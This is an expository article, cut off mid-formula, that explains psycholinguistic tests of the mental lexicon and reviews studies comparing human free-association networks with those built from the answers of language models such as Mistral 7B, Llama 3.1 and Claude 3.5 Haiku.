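# Comparing the mental lexicon of humans and language models with psycholinguistic methods

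## What a mental lexicon is and how psychologists measure it

The mental lexicon is the store of words in a speaker's long-term memory, including their meanings, sounds, spellings and the links between them. Two English speakers' lexicons overlap but are not identical. Psychologists have developed tests to study the mental lexicon, and since 2023 researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

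In a mental lexicon, recalling one word depends on the other words associated with it. People do not recall words in alphabetical order, as Stella, Citraro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cognitive modelling of concepts in the mental lexicon with multilayer networks*, so a mental lexicon has little in common with a printed dictionary. Some everyday errors suggest that people can have a word's meaning in mind without retrieving the right sound, though the two work together in normal speech. A person with a word on the tip of the tongue knows what it means but cannot produce its sound. A person who says "dancing a flamingo" for "dancing a flamenco" has the right meaning in mind but picks a word that merely sounds similar.

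Nobody can observe the mental lexicon directly. Haim and Stella (2026), in *Cognitive Networks for Knowledge Modeling*, give the example that a brain scan cannot show whether a given person stores "happy" and "joyful" as synonyms. Psychologists have to infer what the lexicon is like from what people do with words, such as which word they think of next or how fast they recognise one. The results depend on how people carry out the task as well as on what they have stored. Stella and colleagues also caution that the lexicon may not itself be a network, even where a network describes some of its features accurately.

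### Four kinds of test

In **free association**, a participant sees a cue word, such as *dog*, and responds with the first word that comes to mind, such as *cat*. Psychologists measure the strength of the link between the two words by the proportion of people who give that response. The task works for almost any cue, abstract or concrete, noun or verb. It also picks up several kinds of link, so an association shows that two words are connected but not why. *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) mentions links of meaning (*car* and *automobile*), of spelling (*favor* and *flavor*) and of common phrases (*duty* and *free*).

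**Lexical decision** is a timed task in which people say whether a string of letters is a word. Psychologists often show another word, the prime, just before the string. *An Opponent Process Cerebellar Asymmetry for Regulating Word Association Priming* describes a version in which the string is either *bread* or a pronounceable non-word such as *dreab*, and the prime is either *butter* or *tractor*. People recognise *bread* faster after *butter* than after *tractor*. This effect is called semantic priming, and the usual explanation is that reading *butter* has already partly activated *bread* in memory.

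The semantic priming effect is well established. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo, Heyman and colleagues, 2025) found it in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages, with evidence that its size varies between languages. Its cause is less certain. According to the review *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*, participants may also notice, after reading the second word, that it matches the first, and this can affect their answers. The review also cites studies in which lexical decision was a less reliable indicator of semantic processing than sorting words by meaning.

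In a **semantic fluency** task, a person lists as many members of a category as possible, usually animals, within a minute or two. A list might begin *dog, cat, mouse, lion, tiger*. Researchers assume that words that often appear close together in people's lists are close together in the lexicon. But Haim and Stella note that the data are only a sequence of words, with no explicit information about how they are related. The researcher has to choose a rule for turning neighbours in a list into links, and a list reflects how a person searches memory as well as what is stored there.

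In **word rating** tasks, participants judge one word at a time. A typical item is "How concrete is the word *candle*, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete)?" On other scales, participants judge how pleasant or exciting a word is, or at what age they learned it. Researchers average the ratings from many people to get a number for each word. Ratings show where people place a word on a dimension that the researcher chose in advance. They don't directly measure links between words, and unlike priming they depend on conscious reflection.

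### The Small World of Words

Most comparisons with language models start from free association because the human data are plentiful. Association norms are tables of how often people gave each response to each cue. The largest set in English comes from the Small World of Words project (SWOW), which now collects associations in 20 languages with a shared design, according to *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026).

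The English norms cover 12,282 cues, each with 100 sets of three responses. The researchers collected the responses online between 2011 and 2018 from volunteers they reached through social media, e-mail and university websites. Anyone fluent in English could take part, and the published data include people aged 16 and over. Each participant saw 14 to 18 cues, one after another, and typed the first three words that came to mind for each. Participants could click a button to mark a word as unknown or to stop after one or two responses. The researchers asked them to respond to the cue and not to their own previous answer.

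The researchers expanded the cue list in stages with words from earlier studies, including every cue from the University of South Florida norms, an older American collection of about 5,000 cues. They then removed participants who typed more than one word in over 30% of their responses, gave the same answer to many cues, produced too many strings that were not English words, or did not know most of their cues. They also limited each cue to exactly 100 participants. This left 83,864 people and 3,684,600 possible responses, though 4.3% of second responses and 9.2% of third responses are missing. Some analyses use a slightly smaller list of 12,218 cues because the researchers later merged spelling variants such as *odor* and *odour*.

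Collecting three responses per cue is useful when one answer dominates. For *brewery*, 85% of first responses are *beer*, so first responses alone reveal little about what else people connect with breweries. However, a person's first answer can influence the second. For example, whether somebody first answered *moon* to *sun* affects whether they answer *star* next. The researchers found strong evidence of this influence in only about 1% of the combinations they tested.

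The sample is large but not representative. About 62% of the volunteers were women, the average age was 36, and 81% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Even so, the norms predict people's behaviour in other tasks. A measure of relatedness calculated from the whole network of associations correlates at .81 (1 would be perfect) with people's direct judgements of how closely two words are related.

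### From responses to a network

A semantic network is a graph whose nodes are words and whose edges are links inferred from people's or models' answers. Suppose ten people each give one response to each of six cues.

| Cue | Responses from ten people |
|---|---|
| dog | cat 6, pet 3, cow 1 |
| cat | dog 6, milk 2, pet 2 |
| pet | dog 7, cat 3 |
| milk | cow 7, cheese 3 |
| cow | milk 8, farm 2 |
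| cheese | milk 5, mouse 3, cow 2 |

Turning this table into a network requires several decisions. *Farm* and *mouse* were never cues, so we don't know what responses they would elicit, and researchers commonly leave such words out. One person answered *cow* to *dog*, which might be a real link or a slip. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, a widely used analysis of the South Florida norms, Steyvers and Tenenbaum counted a link only if at least two participants gave the response. Applying that rule here and ignoring which word was the cue leaves seven links: dog–cat, dog–pet, cat–pet, cat–milk, milk–cow, milk–cheese and cow–cheese.

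The **degree** of a word is the number of links it has. The **clustering coefficient** is the share of a word's neighbours that are also linked to each other. For a word with *k* neighbours there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs of neighbours. If *T* of those pairs share a link, then

C = 2*T* / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

*Cat* has three neighbours: *dog*, *pet* and *milk*. Of the three pairs these words form, only *dog*–*pet* is linked, so the clustering coefficient of *cat* is C = 2 × 1 / (3 × 2) = 0.33.

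| Word | Neighbours | Degree | Linked pairs of neighbours | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat, pet | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| cat | dog, pet, milk | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| pet | dog, cat | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| milk | cat, cow, cheese | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| cow | milk, cheese | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| cheese | milk, cow | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The average degree is 14/6, or 2.33. The clustering coefficient of the whole network is the average of the last column, 0.78.

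The **average shortest path length** is the fewest steps needed to get from one word in a network to another, averaged over all pairs of words. Six words make 15 pairs. Seven pairs are linked directly, so they are one step apart. Four pairs are two steps apart, such as *dog* and *milk*, which are connected through *cat*. The other four, such as *dog* and *cow*, are three steps apart. The average is (7 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 15 = 27/15 = 1.8.

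These figures depend on the rules used to build the network. If the single *cow* response to *dog* counted as a link, the average path would fall from 1.8 to 1.53 and clustering from 0.78 to 0.56. Two people answered *milk* to *cat*, but nobody answered *cat* to *milk*. A network that kept the direction of each link would have no path from *milk* to *cat*. In real data, Steyvers and Tenenbaum obtained an average path of 3.04 steps from the South Florida norms when they ignored direction and 4.27 when they kept it. Researchers can therefore compare a human network with a model's network only if they build both by the same rules.

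**Modularity** measures how cleanly a network splits into separate groups of words. The example has two groups, pets and dairy words, joined by a single link. Six of the seven links, or 86%, fall inside a group. Shuffling the links at random while keeping each word's degree would put about half of them inside a group on average. Modularity is the difference between these two shares, here 0.36. Agustín-Llach and Rubio (2024), in *Navigating the Mental Lexicon*, asked learners of English to list words on given topics and found similar groups, each formed around one central word.

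A network has **small-world** structure if its paths are short and its clustering is much higher than chance. The undirected South Florida network, for example, contains 5,018 words, each linked to 22 others on average, or 0.44% of the total. Yet no two words are more than five steps apart, and even *volcano* and *ache* are four steps apart. Short paths alone are not unusual, because a random network of the same size and density has almost the same average path length (3.03). But in a random network, two neighbours of a word are no more likely to be linked than any other two words, so the clustering coefficient is about .004. In the association network it is .186, more than 40 times higher.

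Small-world structure interests psychologists partly because of a theory of how people retrieve words, called **spreading activation**. In this theory, thinking of a word activates it, and the activation passes along its links to other words, weakening as it goes. Suppose *dog* in the example starts with 100 units of activation, and at each step every word keeps half of what it has and shares the other half equally among its neighbours. After one step, *cat* and *pet* have 25 units each. After two steps, *cat* has 31, *milk* has 4 and *cow* still has none. The theory predicts that a person who has just read *dog* will be quickest to recognise *cat*, and will recognise *cow* little or no faster than usual.

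This lets researchers check a network built from one task against behaviour in another. Haim and Stella report that in work by Kumar and colleagues, response times in priming tasks rose steadily with the number of steps between the two words. The paper on *spreadr*, a software package for running such simulations, compared simulated activation with real lexical decision times for 200 pairs of words. Words that received more activation got faster responses, with correlations between −.25 and −.27. The relationship is reliable but weak, accounting for about 6 or 7% of the variation in response time.

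### What language models add

A language model processes text as **tokens**, which are pieces drawn from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A language model represents each token as an **embedding**, a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Earlier programs computed a list for each word from the contexts in which it occurred, so that words used in similar ways received similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Utsumi (2015), in *A Complex Network Approach to Distributional Semantic Models*, linked each word to its nearest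 neighbours according to these earlier lists, and the resulting networks had broadly the same properties as human association networks. Steyvers and Tenenbaum also found small-world structure in Roget's thesaurus and in WordNet, a database of word meanings compiled by linguists. Small-world structure in a language model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model resembles people. The particular links and the exact size of each measure are more informative.

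**Temperature** is the setting that controls how often a model samples less probable words. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives *cat* a probability of 0.6, *pet* 0.3 and *bone* 0.1 after the cue *dog*, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of *cat* approaches 1. Xiao and colleagues left the temperature at each model's default, which was 1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

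The word "Instruct" in that name distinguishes an instruction-tuned model from a base model. A **base model** has learned only to continue text, so if it is shown only the word *dog*, it may write a story or a product description. To study its associations, researchers usually have to write a text whose natural continuation is an association, or else read the probabilities and embeddings directly. An **instruction-tuned model** has had further training to follow requests and will normally comply if asked for the first three words that come to mind, so researchers can give it nearly the same instructions as a human participant.

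### Many people against many samples

Human norms and a model's norms are different kinds of data, even when the cues and instructions are identical. SWOW pools answers from many people, while a model's norms pool many samples from one system. If 60 of 100 people answer *cat* to *dog*, each person might say *cat* about six times in ten, or 60 of them might always say it and the other 40 never. The norms look the same in both cases because they don't record how the same person would answer on other occasions. When a model answers *cat* in 60 of 100 separate chats with the same prompt, only the first explanation is possible, because all the answers come from one set of probabilities. Collecting more samples only gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities.

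The human network also combines answers from many people. Each participant saw at most 18 of the 12,282 cues in one session, so a path from *dog* through *cat* to *milk* usually joins the answers of different people and may not exist in any one person's memory. A model, by contrast, can answer every cue. Psychologists have tried to map individuals' networks, in one case through daily one-hour sessions over about six weeks. Those personal networks were also small-world, but had other properties that pooled networks do not reflect. Such work is rare, and *Measuring individual semantic networks* (2024) warns that a shortage of data may have limited past attempts. People's networks probably differ considerably, since *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* cites evidence that the content, size and connections of a person's network depend on experience.

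Pooled human responses are a reasonable comparison for a model when the question is which words people typically connect, since a model also learns from text by a great many writers. They are less helpful for questions about variety. A model that gives fewer different responses than 100 people do might still vary as much as any one of them would, and norms like SWOW's contain too few responses from each person to check this.

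## Association networks for three models: the LLM World of Words

The LLM World of Words (LWOW) contains the free associations of three language models to the cues from SWOW. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) published it in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* because they knew of no open set of model associations as large as the human norms. LWOW also matches SWOW in the number of repetitions, so researchers can build networks from both datasets by the same rules and compare them directly.

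The models were Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three were small, cheap models from 2023 and 2024, well behind today's best. The dataset's labels do not fully identify the versions used. Mistral AI released several versions of its 7B model, and the label *claude-3-5-haiku-latest* pointed to whichever version Anthropic was offering at the time.

Abramski and colleagues prompted the models instead of analyzing their embeddings. In recent models, a word's embedding changes with the surrounding text, and embeddings are hard to compare between models, let alone with human data. Prompting works with almost any model and yields the same kind of data as an experiment with people, but small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers.

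### Collecting and cleaning the responses

The researchers prompted the model to write the first three words it associated with an input word, separated by commas, with no other text. They asked for answers "as short as possible" and gave one example, the input *sea* with the output *water, beach, sun*. They sent this prompt 100 times for each of the 12,282 cues, to match the 100 participants per cue in SWOW.

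The task differed slightly from the human one. SWOW participants typed their answers one at a time and could mark a word as unknown or stop early, whereas the models had no instructions for declining. The example may also have steered the models towards short, common nouns. The researchers reported neither the temperature setting nor results for other prompts. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) examines how temperature affects word associations.

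The researchers then cleaned the human and model responses in the same way. They put everything in lower case, corrected spelling, changed British spellings to American ones and plurals to singulars (*men* became *man*), and removed *a*, *an*, *the* and *to* from the start of responses. They deleted responses that repeated the cue or another response in the same set of three. Some cues merged in the process, leaving 11,545. When a merged cue had more than 100 sets of responses, the researchers kept 100 at random. When a model produced fewer than 100, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did, they added blanks to reach 100.

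| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 105,367 | 41,369 | 15,275 |
| Missing responses | 9.1% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Words in network before filtering | 116,640 | 105,777 | 42,073 | 17,679 |
| Words in network after filtering | 24,308 | 38,987 | 20,339 | 15,596 |
| Links before filtering | 1,164,026 | 770,458 | 417,697 | 77,698 |
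| Links after filtering | 317,344 | 546,866 | 199,103 | 64,599 |
| Average degree after filtering | 26.1 | 28.1 | 19.6 | 8.3 |

People gave nearly eight times as many different responses as Claude 3.5 Haiku, although they left more blanks. As a rough estimate, found by dividing the unfiltered links by the number of cues, a typical cue drew about 101 different responses from people, 67 from Llama 3.1 8B, 36 from Mistral 7B and 7 from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which repeated the same few words.

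Some of the variety is noise. One SWOW participant typed *accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations*. Mistral 7B gave *input*, *output* and *association*, which echo the prompt, far more often than people did. *Input* is a sensible response to *feedback* but not to *flower*, and the researchers found no systematic way to remove only the bad cases.

### Filtering the networks

To build the networks, Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its responses and weighted each link by the number of times the response occurred. They then ignored the direction of the links, keeping the larger weight when two words were linked in both directions. If *cat* occurred 20 times as a response to *dog*, and *dog* 25 times as a response to *cat*, the link between them has a weight of 25.

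The LLM World of Words filters its networks in three steps, removing every word that is not in WordNet, then every link with a weight of 1, and finally every word outside the largest connected part of the network. The first step removes most nonsense and the second removes flukes. But Mistral 7B's stray *input* and *output* are real words, so they remain wherever they occurred at least twice for a cue.

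These rules keep words that were never cues. In the previous section's six-word example, *farm* and *mouse* dropped out because they were not cues, but here both would stay. At least 12,763 of the 24,308 words in the human network were never cues. The network contains the links from cues to these words, but it has no data on how people would have responded to them.

The filters removed 79% of the words in the human network but only 12% of those in Haiku's, because many human responses were phrases, odd spellings or words that only one person gave. Llama 3.1 8B gave slightly fewer different responses than people before filtering, but its filtered network was 60% larger than the human one, so which of the two gave more varied answers depends on whether one counts before or after filtering.

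### How much of the human network each model reproduces

Abramski and colleagues next compared each model's filtered network with the human one. They compared links only between words that appear in both networks, so that no link would be missing just because one of its words was absent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human words missing from the model's network | 16% | 32% | 41% |
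| Model's words missing from the human network | 47% | 19% | 8% |
| Share of all words found in both | 48% | 59% | 57% |
| Human links missing from the model's network | 70% | 69% | 84% |
| Model's links missing from the human network | 81% | 51% | 24% |
| Share of all links found in both | 13% | 23% | 15% |

The models' networks lack between 69% and 84% of the human links, but the reasons differ by model. The percentages imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku has only about a fifth as many links among the shared words as people do, so it could have reproduced at most about 21% of the human links. It reproduced 16%, and three-quarters of its links are also in the human network.

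Among the shared words, Llama 3.1 8B's network has about 1.6 times as many links as the human network, enough to include every human link. It includes 30% of them, and four-fifths of its own links are absent from the human network. Some of these extra links may be reasonable associations that few people give, and others may be noise, but the researchers did not separate the two. Mistral 7B falls between the other two models, with about half of its links in the human network.

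A second group of people would not reproduce all of the human links either, and Abramski and colleagues did not measure how many they would miss. Many links are weak, and the filter keeps a link only if at least two people give the answer. If 2% of people would answer a cue with a certain word, the chance that at least two people in a new group of 100 would do so is only about 60%. For an answer that 1% of people would give, the chance is 26%. Some of the missing links are therefore missing by chance, but we can't tell what share without comparing two human groups.

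### Spreading activation step by step

Abramski and colleagues used the software package *spreadr* to simulate semantic priming in the networks and check that they contain psychologically useful information. Each word divided its activation among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links, rather than equally as in the earlier example.

Let *a*(*n*) be the activation of word *n* at one step, *r* the proportion that a word keeps, *w*(*m*, *n*) the weight of the link between *m* and *n*, and *s*(*m*) the total weight of all of *m*'s links. At the next step,

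new *a*(*n*) = *r* × *a*(*n*) + (1 − *r*) × Σ *a*(*m*) × *w*(*m*, *n*) / *s*(*m*),

where the sum runs over all the neighbours *m* of *n*. The first part is what the word keeps, and the second is what it receives.

In the six-word example, *dog* links to *cat* with weight 6 and to *pet* with weight 7. If *dog* again starts with 100 units and keeps half, it splits the other 50 between them in the ratio 6 to 7. At the second step, *cat* and *pet* also pass on half of what they have, some of it back to *dog*.

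| Word | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 50 | 40.7 |
| pet | 0 | 26.9 | 30.1 |
| cat | 0 | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| milk | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

In the LWOW simulations, each word also kept half of its activation at each step, and no activation was lost from the network. The starting activation equalled the number of words in the network, and the number of steps was twice the network's diameter, which is the distance between the two words furthest apart.

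With every step, a word's activation depends more on the total weight of its links and less on where the process began, so after this many steps a well-connected word is highly activated whatever the prime was. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling the results, first for each prime across all words and then for each word across all primes.

### The priming test

The human response times came from *The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013), which collected data on 1,661 target words from 768 people. Abramski and colleagues used 50 of these targets, each with one related and one unrelated prime, and printed five as a sample. The times are in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean slower responses.

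| Target | Related prime | Unrelated prime | Time after related prime | Time after unrelated prime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| britain | england | like | 0.75 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| dill | pickle | cane | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| coral | reef | snob | 0.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| clipper | toenail | show | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| christ | jesus | chunk | −0.09 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

In each network, the researchers activated all 100 primes one at a time and recorded how much activation reached the target. They expected *christ*, for example, to receive more activation from *jesus* than from *chunk*. Targets received more activation from related primes in all four networks, which the researchers took as evidence that the datasets are valid.

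They summarised the result with a Wilcoxon test. This test takes the 50 differences between related and unrelated primes, ranks them by size from 1 to 50 regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the differences that go in the expected direction. All the ranks together add up to 1,275. If the type of prime made no difference, the sum would be about half of that, 637.5, with a standard deviation of 103.59. If all 50 differences went in the expected direction, the sum would be 1,275, and

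*z* = (1,275 − 637.5) / 103.59 = 6.154.

The effect size is *z* divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 50 pairs, the largest possible effect size is 6.154 / √50 = 0.870.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size (maximum 0.870) | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.859 | 0.866 |
| Targets that received more activation from the related prime | 50 | 49 | 47 to 49 | 48 or 49 |
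| Correlation of activation with response time | −.626 | −.614 | −.615 | −.662 |

The middle row can be calculated from the effect sizes if no differences are tied. The human network scored 50 out of 50, and each model's network scored at least 47. These scores are too close to the maximum for the test to separate people from models. Two networks could get the same score even if their related primes send very different amounts of activation.

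The targets also seem to have been easy ones, probably picked for their large human priming effects. Abramski and colleagues did not explain how they chose 50 out of 1,661, but the five they printed are in order of the size of the human priming effect, largest first. The website of *The semantic priming project* has a search tool that can select pairs by the size of this effect. The human response times have an effect size of −0.87, so people were faster after the related prime for all or nearly all of the 50 targets. If people were slower after the related prime for even one target in ten in the full data, a random sample of 50 would contain no such target only about once in 200 tries.

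Such a choice would favour any network built from associations. A team that included Cortese and Watson studied 300 associated pairs and found larger priming when the prime and target were strongly associated. These networks contain strong associations, and almost any reasonable set of associations would connect *jesus* with *christ* more closely than *chunk* with *christ*.

The correlations with response time are hardly more informative. Half of the 100 pairs are related and half are not, so a network can produce a strong correlation just by separating the two groups. If every related pair had more activation and a faster response than every unrelated pair, the correlation would be about −.75 even if activation did not predict response time within either group. Claude 3.5 Haiku's network has the strongest correlation of the four, including the human network, although it lacks 84% of the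 human links.

A harder test would use all 1,661 targets and check whether activation predicts which related pairs produce more priming. Even that test would measure priming only in a network built from a model's answers, not in the model itself.

### Overlap and ratings in a 2026 reanalysis

Researchers have used LWOW to study gender bias. Three of the dataset's four authors did so in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025), and *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) also draws on the dataset. Two reanalyses from 2026 are more directly relevant to how closely the models resemble people.

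In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) examined whether models can stand in for people in psychological research. For part of the study, they built networks from three lists of LWOW cues (80 words about personality, 249 about stereotypes and 610 about morality), using nearly the same rules as the original. Fewer than half of the words were common to the human network and any model's network. This overlap is lower than in the original result, but overlap depends heavily on the number of cues.

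| Cues | Words in both: Mistral 7B | Words in both: Llama 3.1 8B | Words in both: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Links in both: Mistral 7B | Links in both: Llama 3.1 8B | Links in both: Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (personality) | 30% | 22% | 20% | 40% | 26% | 41% |
| 249 (stereotypes) | 38% | 27% | 26% | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| 610 (morality) | 41% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 16% | 21% |
| 11,545 (all of LWOW) | 59% | 48% | 57% | 23% | 13% | 15% |

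With more cues, the overlap of words rises because each word has more chances to appear in both networks, but the overlap of links falls. No single percentage therefore describes how much of the human lexicon a model shares, and percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies used cue lists of similar size.

All the networks had small-world structure, as many word networks do. Zhang and Ma measured it with an index that compares each network with random networks in which each word keeps its degree. The index divides the network's clustering coefficient by that of the random networks, does the same for path length, and then divides the first ratio by the second. On the morality list, the human network scored 10.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's scored 28.8, even though Haiku's network had lower clustering (.102 against .140) and longer paths (6.9 steps against 4.0). Haiku's network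 scored higher only because its links are so sparse that the random networks matched to it had almost no clustering. A higher score on this index therefore does not mean that a network is more human-like.

Zhang and Ma also divided each network into groups of closely linked words and compared the models' groups with the human ones. Agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, depending on the model, the list and the method of finding groups. Mistral 7B's groups were usually the closest to the human ones.

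Their most informative test used the whole dataset to predict human ratings of words. They represented each cue by its responses, giving more weight to those that occurred more often than chance would predict. To predict a word's rating, they averaged the ratings of the words with the most similar responses. They then correlated the predictions with the human ratings, using 8,725 words for the first three scales below and 10,662 for concreteness.

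| Rating | People | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | .859 | .813 | .795 | .770 |
| Excitement | .687 | .636 | .615 | .597 |
| Feeling of control | .747 | .703 | .690 | .664 |
| Concreteness | .863 | .821 | .833 | .776 |

Human associations predicted all four ratings best, by margins of .03 to .09. None of the scores is near the maximum, and even the smallest margin is statistically reliable because the test covers thousands of words. Unlike the priming test, this test distinguishes people from models. Still, the models' associations contain most of the information about these ratings that human associations do.

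Part of the explanation may be that people gave more varied responses, which would make it easier to find words with similar meanings. But variety cannot explain everything, because Llama 3.1 8B gave almost seven times as many different responses as Claude 3.5 Haiku and still did worse on every scale. This suggests that many of the links found only in Llama's network are noise, or at least carry little of the information people use when they rate words.

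### Whether associations and categories are separate structures

The other reanalysis, *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026), combined the associations with two other kinds of link. It built three networks, or layers, for each of three groups: people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first layer links words to their free associations. The second links each word to the words in its definition, so *doctor* might connect to *person*, *licensed*, *practice* and *medicine*. The third links words by category, through synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms, so *doctor* connects to *physician* and *neurologist*.

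The researchers then tested whether all three layers are needed. Merging two layers loses little information if they have nearly the same pattern of links. The method repeatedly merges the two layers whose combination loses the least information, until one layer is left. At each stage, the researchers calculated a score that is highest for the arrangement that keeps the most information with the least repetition. If the score is highest when all the layers are separate, the network is called **irreducible**.

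Only the human network was irreducible. For both models, the best arrangement merged the association and category layers and kept the definitions separate. The researchers found a likely reason, which is that the models often gave associations when asked for category relations. For example, *chair* has no antonym, but a model asked for one would tend to offer a word like *table* rather than leave the answer blank. The researchers concluded that the models may lack some of people's knowledge of categories.

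The evidence does not support this conclusion, because no participants supplied the "human" definitions and categories. Both layers came from WordNet, a reference work that linguists carefully compiled, while the models generated theirs in response to prompts. A person asked to name the opposite of *chair* might well answer *table* too. The models' category layers have more links per word than WordNet's: 18 for Mistral 7B and 8 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 for WordNet. But Llama's layers merged even though its figure is close to WordNet's, so the number of links alone does not explain the result.

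Two further comparisons could settle the matter. Researchers could ask people for definitions, synonyms and antonyms with the same prompts and see whether the resulting layers stay separate. They could also combine each model's associations with WordNet's categories. If the models' associations stayed separate from those categories too, the original result would reflect the difference between a reference work and quick answers, not between people and models.

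## GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in a million association trials

The LWOW models were small and got the same prompt every time. Xiao and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Before every cue, they told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, matching a real SWOW participant. The models' answers were about as good as human answers at predicting how closely related people think two words are, but they were much less varied.

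Both models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best. The abstract refers to "GPT-4", but Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o and did not specify which of its several versions.

### Matching each trial to a person

Xiao and colleagues kept only the SWOW trials from native English speakers. This left 1,061,729 trials for 12,281 cues, with 63 to 100 trials per cue and an average of 86. For each human trial, they ran one trial on each model, in a new chat with a single cue, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

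The prompt opened with the participant's age, sex, education, dialect and location. In the example Xiao and colleagues published, the participant is a 33-year-old female native speaker who grew up in Australia. The instructions then described the task as a game that helps scientists study "our mental dictionary", and asked for the first three words that come to mind. The cue in this example was *although*, and the model answered *but*, *however* and *yet*. Unlike the LWOW models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could decline by writing "unknown word".

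Because the descriptions varied, a model's norms for one cue combine answers to many different prompts. If this has any effect, it should make the answers more varied. Xiao and colleagues did not run the models without the descriptions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The two models also ran at different temperatures, 1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, so any difference between their results could come from the settings instead of the models.

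### Association frequency and reaction times

A word's **association frequency** is the number of times it occurs as a response across all cues. *Water* scores highly because many cues bring it to mind. Psychologists use association frequency to measure how prominent a word is in the lexicon, and people tend to react faster to prominent words.

Xiao and colleagues counted association frequencies in the human norms and in each model's norms, then correlated them with human reaction times in lexical decision, naming (reading a word aloud) and semantic decision (judging whether a word is concrete or abstract). They repeated the analysis controlling for how common each word is in everyday language. The table gives the correlations without their signs.

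| Task | Word frequency held constant | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision (11,928 words) | No | .54 | .39 | .33 |
| | Yes | .27 | .18 | .13 |
| Naming (11,968 words) | No | .39 | .25 | .22 |
| | Yes | .18 | .08 | .05 |
| Semantic decision (3,932 words) | No | .31 | .17 | .25 |
| | Yes | .19 | .05 | .15 |

Human associations predicted reaction times best in every row. In lexical decision, they accounted for 29% of the variation, compared with 15% for GPT-4o's associations and 11% for Llama's. The low variety of the models' responses may be part of the reason. If a model gives few different responses, many words have counts at or near zero, which makes moderately prominent words hard to tell from obscure ones.

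Xiao and colleagues concluded that the models mainly capture simple statistics such as word frequency rather than deeper associations. The table only partly supports this. In lexical decision, holding word frequency constant halves the human correlation and reduces GPT-4o's by slightly more than half, so the two depend on word frequency to a similar degree. In semantic decision, about 60% of both the human and Llama correlations remains when word frequency is held constant. The naming results and GPT-4o's semantic decision results fit the conclusion better.

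Llama did clearly better than GPT-4o on semantic decision, even though that task depends on meaning more than the other two do. This is also an exception to the paper's summary that GPT-4o was consistently the more human-like model.

The researchers also compared the 100 words with the highest association frequencies in each set of norms. GPT-4o's list shared 54 words with the human list, and Llama's shared 43. *Water* and *money* ranked highly in all three lists. *Computer* was more prominent in the models' lists than in the human list, while *sex* was less prominent, which Xiao and colleagues suggest may be due to developers' restrictions on vulgar content.

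Two lists of 100 words drawn at random from about 12,000 would share about one word, so both overlaps are far above chance. But the comparison treats a word ranked 101st as missing. As with the LWOW overlaps, there is also no figure for the overlap between two groups of people, so it is unclear whether 54 is low.

### Random-walk relatedness

Association frequency describes single words. To measure how closely two words are related, Xiao and colleagues used a method from the SWOW project called **random-walk relatedness**. Two words are related by this measure if chains of associations from each lead to the same words, even if nobody gives one word as a response to the other.

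The calculation has three steps. The first reduces the weight of responses that occur for many cues, since *water* reveals less about a cue than *umbrella* does. If *p*(*r*|*c*) is the share of response *r* among the answers to cue *c*, and *p*(*r*) is its average share over all cues, the weight is

log₂ ( *p*(*r*|*c*) / *p*(*r*) ),

with negative values set to 0. The weights for each cue are then rescaled to add up to 1, giving a table *P*.

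The second step adds up paths of every length. With a number α between 0 and 1 that makes longer paths count for less, the total is

*G* = *I* + α*P* + α²*P*² + α³*P*³ + … = (*I* − α*P*)⁻¹,

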